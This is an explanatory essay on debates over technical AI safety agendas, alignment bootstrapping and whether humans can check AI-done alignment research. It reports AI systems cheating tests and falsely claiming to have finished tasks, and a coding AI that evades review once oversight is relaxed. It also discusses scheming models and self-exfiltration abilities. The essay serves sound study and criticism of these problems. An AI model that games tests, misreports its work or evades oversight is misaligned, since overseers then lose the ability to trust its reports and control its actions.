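The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries about human extinction, but he rejects the idea that technical safety work is good regardless of its social context. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argued that people can misuse any technical advance in safety or alignment, and gave three examples. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who is building an unsafe AI. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next model faster, which may intensify the race between them. A truthful AI will also give truthful answers to someone who needs help with a dangerous project.

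AI developers describe all three aims as safety work, and Critch did not oppose any of them. He wanted researchers to work out who would receive their results and what those people would do with them, though he admitted that he had no simple rule for doing so. A company that applied this to its agenda would forecast, for each research direction, how it, its competitors and governments would use a success. One reader of his essay gave an example in which the effect of a result depends on who receives it. A published demonstration that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model warns everybody, but if only one unscrupulous company has the finding, it may only help that company strip them.

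Other readers thought he had attacked a view that few people hold, since most safety researchers believe only that their work will probably help. One argued that if an obedient AI helps someone to do harm, alignment has succeeded and something else has gone wrong. On this view, work on obedience is worthwhile as long as an AI that nobody can direct is a greater danger than an obedient one that people misuse. A reader who called himself an optimist guessed that in about half of the ways AI could go badly, someone would already have solved the technical problem of alignment. If so, a company that fully succeeded at its technical agenda would have removed about half the danger.

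Shah and colleagues point out that technical work can help institutions too. If developers can train a model towards any target they choose, a government can require behaviour that would be hard to put into precise rules. But Critch observed that when companies can make AI do what people want, they use that ability almost at once to ship products. Governments would have to make their demands quickly to benefit from it too.

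Better alignment may also encourage people to take more risk. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the researcher David Krueger called this the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner then has a strong incentive to deploy it. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, while the owner's chance of dying is only one in a million.

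### Safety as a property of the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for hazards across a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Nancy Leveson helped develop the discipline for settings where software controls dangerous machinery. Dobbe wrote two months before DeepMind published its agenda, but his argument applies to any agenda that looks for safety mainly in the model.

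Roel Dobbe argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. A single component can be reliable, but safety depends on how all the components behave together in their surroundings. A more accurate facial recognition system may do more harm if the people using it want to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Flying remains safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots have live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe had already called for hazard analyses that include the context of use, the people affected and the surrounding institutions.

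Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside in DeepMind's agenda on the grounds that safety engineering keeps accidents under control, and they cite a book by Leveson as support. According to Dobbe, engineers in Leveson's discipline control accidents by designing the technical and human parts of a system together, starting from the hazards of a particular use. So the agenda can leave out mistakes only if someone else does that work.

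His argument is weaker for misalignment because a misaligned AI, unlike a faulty weather forecast, might misbehave precisely when nobody is checking. Surrounding such a model with checks therefore helps less than it does in aviation, and the model's own reliability matters more. DeepMind also has a second line of defence at the level of the system, which limits what the AI can reach and monitors what it does. But that system consists mostly of software, and the agenda has little on the managers who decide how much checking to fund.

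Dobbe wants engineers to set safety requirements for a specific use and derive from them what the model must do. He would hold developers and the organisations deploying the system responsible for any kind of failure that developers can foresee, because ordinary users cannot be expected to spot it. He doubts that anyone can specify safety this way for a model meant for every use, and recommends simpler systems in many safety-critical settings. In an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. This goes further than his argument, which shows only that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. A hospital or an airline could still certify the model for a particular use.

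The Edinburgh Futures Institute, in an essay on its data and AI ethics blog, gives two cases in which narrow expertise harmed people. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in cars at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. Both cases show that engineers may not know what to test unless people outside their field tell them. Neither shows that technical work was the wrong approach, since better testing could have caught both faults.

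### What counts as AGI

A hazard analysis also needs a description of the system, and critics doubted that DeepMind had one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, where Dobbe once worked, said that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically" (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

DeepMind's definition compares AI with the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so it depends on who counts as skilled. Filan pointed out that anyone who learns ten words of a rare language knows it better than 99% of people. Albanie replied that the comparison covers only adults who have the skill, and for juggling he would count people who can manage perhaps three balls. He accepted that the definition is not entirely self-contained, because someone has to choose the comparison group. An AI could therefore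 pass or fail depending on whether evaluators compare it with hobbyists or professionals.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the approach works under more than one definition of AGI and that a strict definition was not central to the argument. That is a fair reply on misuse, because a company can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without deciding whether the model is AGI. But Shah and colleagues also use their chosen level of AGI to separate the systems they cover from the superintelligence they leave for later, and a vague boundary makes it hard for outsiders to tell when that later work is due.

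Khlaaf's point differs from that of Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science, who, according to Nolan, has argued that today's language models cannot match human intelligence across all domains. If Marcus is right, DeepMind is preparing for something distant, and more of the near-term danger lies in the ordinary uses it left out.

### A hospital that cuts its checks

A hospital might use a language model that follows instructions and reports patients' records faithfully to draft medication orders. Shah and colleagues themselves note that medical staff often pass on vital information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only digital records may decide badly. If this made one draft in 200 dangerous, a hospital producing 2,000 drafts a week would have ten dangerous ones. If a pharmacist checked every draft with the ward and caught 95% of the dangerous ones, about one would still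 get through every two weeks.

A new version of the model then halves the error rate. The managers are short of money and impressed by the record, so they have pharmacists check only one draft in ten. The pharmacists now catch about 0.5 of the five dangerous drafts a week, and about 4.5 reach patients, nine times as many as before.

DeepMind's scheme classes each bad order as a mistake, because nobody misused the model and the model did not know what it was missing. The hospital has already tried the first remedy, a more capable model. An automatic check would read the same incomplete records. A gradual rollout would look reassuring while pharmacists were still checking everything. The managers' decision has no clear place in the scheme. It is not an AI mistake, and Shah and colleagues reserve "structural" for harm that one person could not have prevented by acting differently, whereas a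 single manager could have kept the pharmacists.

Dobbe would have the hospital start from the hazard that a patient receives a drug someone on the ward knew to be dangerous. The hospital could then require wards to record such warnings, pharmacists to confirm high-risk orders in person, and managers to show from a fully checked sample that errors will stay low before cutting any checks. The model's error rate would be one of several measures.

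The same thing can happen inside an AI company, where engineers review code written by AI and staff respond to alerts from monitors, so the concern remains even if DeepMind answers that a few medication errors, however bad, do not threaten humanity. In one scenario that Shah and colleagues describe, developers gain confidence in a coding AI and give it more permissions and less oversight. The AI has learned to get its code accepted rather than to write good code, and it uses its new freedom to evade review. They rightly class this as misalignment, but the developers' decision to relax oversight gave the AI its opportunity. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken the defences against misalignment, the part of the problem that DeepMind kept for itself.

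### Who has the other half

Developers can reply that leaving governance to others does not mean denying its importance. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". They point out that if one developer blocks dangerous requests and others don't, a criminal will use another company's model. Mowshowitz, otherwise a tough critic, defended them on this point. He thought Google was in no position to govern the industry, and that the honest course was to lay out the whole problem and say which parts it would work on.

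Some academics also oppose putting everything into one assessment. *Risk of What*, a paper on how to define harm in AI safety, accepts that safety should cover psychological harm but not systemic harms in general, because including those would make safety engineers responsible for a huge range of bad outcomes that their methods for identifying and measuring risk cannot handle. This is a good reason not to ask DeepMind's engineers to solve inequality or dictatorship. It is a much weaker argument in the hospital case, where the hazard is specific and the pharmacists can count the errors.

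The defence of a purely technical agenda works only if others take on the non-technical half of the problem, and so far they have done so unevenly. Hospitals have inspectors, and pharmacists have legal duties, so a regulator could stop the managers in the example. Shah and colleagues also cite a statement by the leaders of the United States and China that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

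Dobbe found that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models had assigned technical and non-technical measures to different working groups. He also objected that the product standards behind the EU's AI law deal mostly with technical measures, and that industry dominates the bodies that write them. The International AI Safety Report discussed system safety but left it out of its executive summary. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research.

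In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He was asking others to take on the part of the problem that technical work doesn't cover, three years after OpenAI had announced its plan to align superintelligence.

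Lazar, a philosopher who writes on AI and political power, has since changed his mind about part of this dispute. In 2023 he and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. In 2026 he wrote that he had been a prominent sceptic and had been wrong, and that people who had warned about loss of control had been right. He still doubted that AI would cause human extinction, but said this doubt rested mostly on a belief in human resilience and no longer seemed very important. He did not withdraw the claim that technical work is insufficient, but he gave up one common reason for it, the belief that the agendas addressed a danger that was not real.

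## Handing alignment research to AI

Besides leaving governance to others, some developers leave part of the technical work to AI systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's Superalignment plan of 2023 went furthest. Critics call its method "alignment bootstrapping", and it has four steps:

1. Build an AI system that can do alignment research about as well as a human expert.
2. Align that system with existing methods, such as human feedback and AI help in judging its work, and test it for signs of deception.
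3. Run many copies, so that they do far more research than the human field can.
4. Have them work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, hand the research over to it, and repeat until the methods are good enough for superintelligence.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* that having AI do alignment research is central to the agendas of DeepMind and Anthropic. A co-author of the DeepMind paper disputes this in DeepMind's case.

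### Leike's case

Leike told Filan in an AXRP interview that he pictured AI replacing tasks rather than people. The system would run experiments, interpret results and suggest next steps, while people moved to work it could not yet do. He expected the industry to automate ordinary machine learning work regardless. His team's job was to automate the less well-defined work that remained, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

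Large speed-ups require AI to do almost all of the work. If it does 90% instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, research goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes 100 times faster, and at 99.9% it goes 1,000 times faster. Leike was aiming for 99% or 99.9%. He also spoke of AI researchers doing thousands of years of work every week. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay prompted by the interview, calculates that even one thousand years a week would require automating about 99.998% of the work.

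Leike's main reason for optimism was that judging research is easier than producing it. A reader can recognise that a paper has a good idea and convincing experiments even if they could not have written it. He thought an AI that only helps a person judge work would also be easier to align than the AI that does the work, because its task is simpler, so developers can align the assistant first. The person and the assistant can then supervise a system on a harder task, and that system can help to judge something harder still. In his example, people are bad at finding bugs in computer code but can usually recognise one when a second model points it out.

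He also thought OpenAI could train an AI alignment researcher in ways that sacrificed some ability for more confidence in its behaviour. A chatbot that is safer but less capable than its rivals loses customers, but an alignment researcher only has to be useful to its developer, whose alternative is hiring more people.

Under Leike's timetable, OpenAI would know which alignment techniques to use by mid-2025 and mostly finish the automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year to align superintelligence. OpenAI had tried GPT-4 as a research assistant and found that it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. Leike wasn't worried that later models might also fall short, because superintelligence would then be further off and OpenAI would have more time. This is a good answer if AI progress is slow in general, but it doesn't cover the case where AI becomes good at building more capable AI before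 it becomes good at alignment.

### Trusting the first helper

Researchers want an AI helper in order to solve alignment, but they need to solve some of alignment before they can safely build the helper. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* compares this to a petrol engine, which needs moving pistons to ignite its fuel and burning fuel to move its pistons. An electric starter motor gets the pistons moving. In alignment, today's methods would play that role, applied to a helper weak enough for them to work.

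This solution requires the AI helper to be easier to align than a superintelligence. Otherwise developers have two equally hard problems instead of one. The essay gives three reasons to think the helper is easier to align. "Do alignment research" is a narrower goal than "make humanity flourish", people can judge the results more easily, and developers can run more copies of a human-level system instead of building a smarter one.

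In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Mowshowitz praised the resources OpenAI had committed but disputed that its goal was narrow. He argued that alignment draws on so much general skill and knowledge that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, so OpenAI would have to align an AGI at the first step. The system's ability would also have to fall within a small range, because a helper below human level would be no use and one above it might be misaligned without anyone noticing. Soares goes further and thinks that training an AI to do scientific research of real importance, including alignment research, is dangerous in itself, according to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary he helped revise.

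Filan put a similar objection to Leike, saying that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination sounds dangerous. Leike replied that the order in which models gain skills is an empirical question. He said developers can measure how well a model can keep its lies consistent, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare these abilities with how much it helps. He also doubted that the model needed long-term goals. It could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and a simple program could string the tasks together.

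Filan thought this conflicted with automating 99.9% of the research, since choosing the next experiment well requires keeping the whole problem in view. Leike answered that the model's instructions could state the overall aim, while a person rewarded each suggestion immediately, based on whether it looked like a good direction. This would probably make the model safer, because training never rewards it for pursuing a distant goal. But the person giving the reward then has to make the long-range judgement, which requires being good at recognising promising alignment research.

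Even a mostly trustworthy first AI helper might not be enough. Mowshowitz compared the succession of AI systems to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as players pass it along. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody caught, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). He thought developers who accept "good enough" alignment at human level must believe they can later recover what they lost.

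The calculation assumes that no generation repairs its predecessors' mistakes. If Christiano's reply to Soares is right, later generations might repair them, because an aligned system would look for flaws in itself and its successor. So the dispute is partly about whether errors accumulate or shrink over generations. Mowshowitz would first have a less capable system try to align a more capable one, which developers can do with models that pose no danger.

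### Which research speeds up first

A system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too. Mowshowitz worried that the whole project was capability work in disguise, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended that. Leike agreed that his AI helper could improve AI in general, but argued that people could use the current model for alignment during the months it takes to train the next large one. He added that far more people already work on capabilities, so the same amount of extra AI labour would make a bigger difference to alignment.

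Suppose that at today's pace companies would reach dangerous capability in three years and researchers would solve alignment in six. If AI makes both kinds of research three times faster, dangerous capability arrives in one year and the alignment solution in two. The gap shrinks from three years to one, but dangerous capability still comes first. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as capability research, which here means more than sixfold.

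The requirement becomes stricter if AI help comes late. After two years at the ordinary pace, one year of capability work and four years of alignment work would remain, so alignment research would have to speed up more than four times as much as capability research. For this reason, one reader of Lermen's post (below) argued that because capability research tends to speed up first, alignment research should be automated as soon as possible. If the pace of alignment research doubled today and capability research stayed the same, both would take three years.

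Simon Lermen's *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025) replies to William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. MacAskill had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He thought the book skipped the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models. He also thought sudden large leaps in intelligence were unlikely.

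Lermen answered that a gradual transition is only one of several things the plan needs. AI must also become good at alignment research during that period, people must be able to tell it what to do and check the results, the problem must be one that this labour can solve, and nobody else may build dangerous AI in the meantime. He expected capability research to speed up first because its results are easier to specify and verify, and he pointed to AI that already helps design chips, speed up matrix multiplication and generate training data. He did not rule out a sudden leap, since AI reached superhuman skill at Go within days by playing against itself. MacAskill's "slow" transition meant months to years, which Lermen thought was still very little time.

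MacAskill has since given an estimate in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by MIRI's Rob. His best guess is that the world will get three to five years of progress in one year once AI fully automates AI research, though he puts perhaps 10–20% on much more progress than that. At three to five times the normal pace, the three years of capability work in the example above would take between seven months and a year, so the six years of alignment work would have to go more than six to ten times faster to finish first. MacAskill does not expect AI labour to manage this alone. He calls the acceleration the key challenge, and wants to slow it, contain untrustworthy systems to gain time, and try many technical and political measures together.

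A forecast called *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares how much AI could speed up capability and safety research. Its author spent about a week rating ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect the speedup, then averaged those ratings with ones from three chatbots. The five capability areas averaged 6.45 and the five safety areas 5.21. Capability research scored much higher on feedback, meaning how easily people can tell whether something worked (about 7.5 against 3.4). Safety research scored much higher on the need for labour (about 8.1 against 4.5), because extra researchers, human or AI, help less where progress depends on computing power. A commenter on Dickens's essay relied on this second point to argue that alignment might speed up more than capabilities.

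The forecast gives the two factors equal weight, and they nearly cancel. Capability research scores higher because it is also more routine, companies have more reason to automate it, and a misaligned AI would have less reason to sabotage it. The two groups would tie only if the need for labour counted for more than twice as much. The scores are guesses and don't measure speed-up, so they can't show whether alignment could go two or four times faster than capabilities. The averages also don't show the differences within safety research. Testing for dangerous capabilities and containing untrustworthy AI both score higher than designing better pretraining methods, while alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas.

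Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that there will be a usable period at all. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on Windows On Theory, he argues that AI improves unevenly and that many companies deploy it at once. He expects AI to be in use where it could do great harm before anyone has a superhuman safety researcher. He also thinks people would need time to adopt such a researcher's discoveries. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

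### The people who check the work

A commenter who agreed with Lermen's conclusion thought that several of his arguments did not address the best version of the plan, in which a company has a lead over its rivals and is really trying. The commenter objected that even then, AI would produce research that looks good, and only skilled people could tell whether it was good. These people would have to judge the research both to train the system and to check its findings, and they would often disagree.

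The essay on automation assumes that a person needs 100 hours to write a paper and one hour to evaluate it, so AI that writes the papers makes research 100 times faster. If evaluation takes 33 hours, the gain is about threefold, and if it takes longer than writing the paper, the AI slows research down. The commenter had found that language models make hard-to-spot mistakes in mathematical proofs, and so guessed that the real gain would probably be no more than threefold. Errors that reviewers miss would also do harm beyond the lost time. A threefold gain would be well below the sixfold gain in the timing example, and checking slows capability researchers less, because a benchmark score or a faster program shows them whether a change worked.

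Another commenter expected tools that flag likely mistakes to make checking much faster. Leike's plan relies on the same hope, since his assistants are meant to help people judge research. If they work, checking a paper takes less time with each generation of assistants, but if they mainly make papers look more convincing, people can spend just as long on each one and catch fewer mistakes.

Lermen also asked what AI systems would do as alignment researchers. He accepted that they could help with interpretability, but an AI that was trying to mislead people could give them false explanations. Even detecting that a model is plotting would not show people how to build one that doesn't plot. He compared alignment to an excavation. The site may be all sand, which enough workers can shovel away, or there may be bedrock underneath that needs a breakthrough of genius. Human-level AI labour would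 help with the sand, but he thought bedrock more likely.

Leike had a partial answer. He expected the first AI systems doing alignment research to improve the alignment of their successors, and a more capable generation to work on aligning superintelligence, which he thought might need learning methods with mathematical guarantees. If Lermen is right about the bedrock, that later generation will have to make the breakthrough, and by then people will be relying on the earlier handovers having gone well.

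### Spending the lead

Dickens doubts that companies will carry out the plan even if it would work. They assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and he sees no reason to think they will assign human-level AI differently. He expects the second-placed company to be only months behind, so the leader will say, as it does now, that it cannot slow down. Lermen thought Anthropic or OpenAI might be careful, but that many other companies would not be.

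Some evidence supports Dickens. OpenAI broke its pledge of computing power for Superalignment, and Leike himself described the pressure in his interview. He imagined a system that could earn a billion dollars a week while a few experts were still worried but had only inconclusive tests, making each week of delay harder to defend. He proposed getting very good at measuring alignment. That would help when the measurement was clear, but a company would still have to act on a bad result.

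A commenter on Dickens's essay answered that the plan may not need companies to change their priorities. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, the labour that 5% buys grows more powerful as AI improves and the problem gets harder. Barak also prefers giving safety a constant share of computing power, provided the share is large enough, to putting safety work first for a while. In the timing example, a constant share would be enough only if alignment research gained more than twice as much from AI as capability research did, for instance because limited computing power held capability research back.

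*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* uses a simple model to show what a company or coalition could do if it did change its priorities. In the model, a cautious group keeps its lead until further progress would risk an AI takeover, then stops capability work and puts everything into alignment. If its AI needs 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to match one second of a human researcher's progress, computers that produce 20 million tokens a second would do the work of 200,000 people. In a month, they would do more work than the roughly 300 safety researchers Aschenbrenner counted in 2023 would do in 50 years.

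But a single copy produces only about 50 tokens a second, so on these figures it thinks at half human speed. Two hundred thousand researchers can test many ideas at once, but they can't do much to speed up a series of discoveries in which each depends on the last. The model also assumes that the AI does its research safely and that its work is as useful as a person's, which are the points in dispute. If those assumptions hold, the model shows that even a lead of a few months could be very valuable, provided the leader uses it.

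In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Dickens argued more broadly that companies plan to use a method nobody has ever tried on a problem of unknown difficulty, one so hard that they don't expect to solve it themselves. He compared them to a space agency that builds rockets from wood and reports progress because it has switched from maple to oak. He said he could respect a company that admitted its plan was dangerous, said it would rather slow down along with everyone else, and continued only because others would do worse. The 2026 warning about scaling from OpenAI's chief scientist came closer to that than the 2023 announcement had.

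Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this criticism but defends the attempt. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he argues that making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work, which people may have to do quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development. He thinks it is unwise to count on the alternatives, so he wants people to try "extremely hard" to make automation work, despite the many ways it could fail. Dickens would prefer a global slowdown. The two positions are partly compatible, because a slowdown would also give automated alignment research more time to succeed. But a company that cites the plan as a reason not to slow down has to show that it can work without a slowdown.

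### What developers claimed in autumn 2026

In "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under the direction of people who set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

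In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is a poor measure of how much AI sped up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went on as before, research would be only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35), though AI presumably helps with much of the rest too.

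Both companies were describing AI research in general, and neither headline figure shows how much of the automated work was alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI's goal was an automated alignment researcher, which Leike wanted mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher, due about nine months after Superalignment's deadline for solving the whole problem. That is roughly the order Lermen predicted, but confirming it would require separate figures for safety and capability research.

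The intern also differs from the helper Leike described in 2023, which would finish each task within a few thousand tokens and so never need to pursue a long-term goal. A system that does several days' worth of research has to plan and recover from mistakes. It is more useful than Leike's helper and closer to the kind of system that worried Filan.

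## Whether humans can check alignment research done by AI

Automating alignment research helps only if people can tell good results from bad ones. Leike thought they could, because he considered research easier to judge than to produce. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in detail against relying on this ability. They say the bootstrapping plan could convince a developer that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI systems involved is trying to deceive anyone.

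They assume that the developer has already confirmed that its research agents are not scheming, meaning that the agents do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. An agent that is not scheming might still exploit a badly designed test to get a high score. They also leave aside the case in which people and AI together fail to find a way to align the next system, because the developer would know that it had failed. They worry about research that appears to succeed but contains mistakes that nobody notices before the system is in use.

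### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Each round of the plan has to end in what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. It might be a safety case, a risk report or one person's considered judgement. The estimated risk has to be low, and it has to be calibrated, meaning that if a developer puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred systems, about one should turn out to be scheming.

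Bowkis and colleagues take their main distinction from Leike, who wrote about crisp and fuzzy tasks in 2024. A crisp task, such as checking whether a mathematical proof is valid, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the result. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People reliably recognise pictures of buses, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The difficulty lies in hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. A developer can reduce random mistakes by hiring more reviewers and averaging their judgements, but if reviewers all tend to make the same mistake, adding more of them only makes everyone more confident.

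An overall safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. The first is deciding what a measurement implies about alignment. Researchers cannot give a powerful system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, small models trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal computations. They must then judge how much they can infer about the real system from each result. The second task is combining many such results into a single estimate. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do most of this judging at first, while AI writes code and runs experiments. Later, AI would propose the measures and draft the assessments, and people would act more like a research funder.

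Scientists have often judged questions like these badly, and science has progressed anyway. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment researchers cannot count on it at all, since a developer might discover the error only by deploying a misaligned system.

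Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for the same team, supports Lermen's view that AI will speed up capability research first. Capability researchers can eventually test an idea by whether it raises a benchmark score, and the company survives a bad result. Medical researchers often have to choose between safe evidence and direct evidence. Testing a drug in a petri dish harms nobody but may mislead, while giving it to a patient is informative but may kill them. Griffin doubts that any test of alignment is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If he is right, automated alignment research could fall behind capability research even if alignment is solvable in principle.

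### Mistakes in a single result

AI systems already make errors on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates come from tasks designed to have no honest solution, so they say little about ordinary work, and people can currently catch many such errors quite easily. Human researchers make mistakes too. The argument therefore depends on whether mistakes in AI research are harder to catch, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think so:

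- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
- Copies of one model share weights, training data and training methods, so they tend to be wrong in the same way.
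- AI can produce far more research than people can, which makes the connections between results harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Aligning superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow, and then they cannot find the errors at all.

Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 83 errors and miss 17. If training on the reviewers' verdicts then removes the same proportion of each kind, the next batch contains 9 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones, of which reviewers catch about 10 and miss about 7. The research has improved, but reviewers now miss 43% of its errors instead of 17%, and anyone who judges quality by the number of errors caught will overestimate the improvement.

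Bowkis and colleagues support these reasons with plausible mechanisms but do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. Their last reason applies only to future systems. The effect could become more serious once AI agents invent the measures of alignment that other agents try to improve, because a flaw in a measure would affect every result that relied on it.

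### Mistakes in combining results

An assessment can also be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how language models behave, such as the idea that training selects one character from the many a model has learned to play. An error in that theory would undermine all ten papers at once.

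Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is misaligned and give it ten tests. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one passes each test one time in three. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model passes all ten with probability (1/3)^10, or about 0.000017. The chance that a model with ten passes is misaligned is then 0.000017 ÷ 1.000017, or about 0.0017%.

If there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, a misaligned model passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10, or just over 0.1. The chance that a model passing all ten is misaligned then rises to about 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%, more than 5,000 times higher than before.

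| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if the tests are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After three tests, extra tests barely help unless they have different weaknesses. If the ten tests came in two groups of five, each group with a separate 10% chance of a flaw, the figure would fall to about 1.1%. But researchers would have to know that the flaws were separate. Banks failed at a similar problem before 2008, when they priced mortgage securities using data from years in which house prices had only risen.

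One reply is that people will trust AI research less. Reviewers who correctly put the chance of a shared flaw at 10% will correctly estimate the risk at about 9%. But they can't reach a low figure however many papers the AI writes, so the developer gains much less from its AI researchers. Reviewers who put the chance at 0.1% when it is 10% will estimate the risk at about 0.1%, roughly ninety times too low. In both cases the result depends almost entirely on their estimate of the chance of a shared flaw, which is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people make badly.

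Some shared weaknesses are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem connected. Shared weaknesses can also appear suddenly, since if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it could not would fail at once. Asking an AI to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would then depend on the AI's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods from forecasting and from safety cases in other industries might help, including diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

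### Two remedies that might not work

If people cannot reliably judge an AI's work on these tasks, training it on their approval won't make it good at them. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives, the same two that OpenAI proposed for Superalignment in 2023.

One approach is to train an agent on tasks people can check and rely on it to generalise to tasks they can't. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. But its training would be only as good as the existing tests, and if nobody can judge the new experiments, nobody can measure whether the skill carried over. Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to be enough, and they might point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, though it is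 fuzzy, so models could learn it directly from feedback.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, has since left the institute to co-found Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had disagreed about generalisation since they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to stay good as it scaled up. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere above human level, where developers have no data. His example was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022 that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team taught it to write poetry. Sparrow is weak evidence about newer models, which generalise better, as his interviewer suggested. Irving accepted that they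 might, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily.

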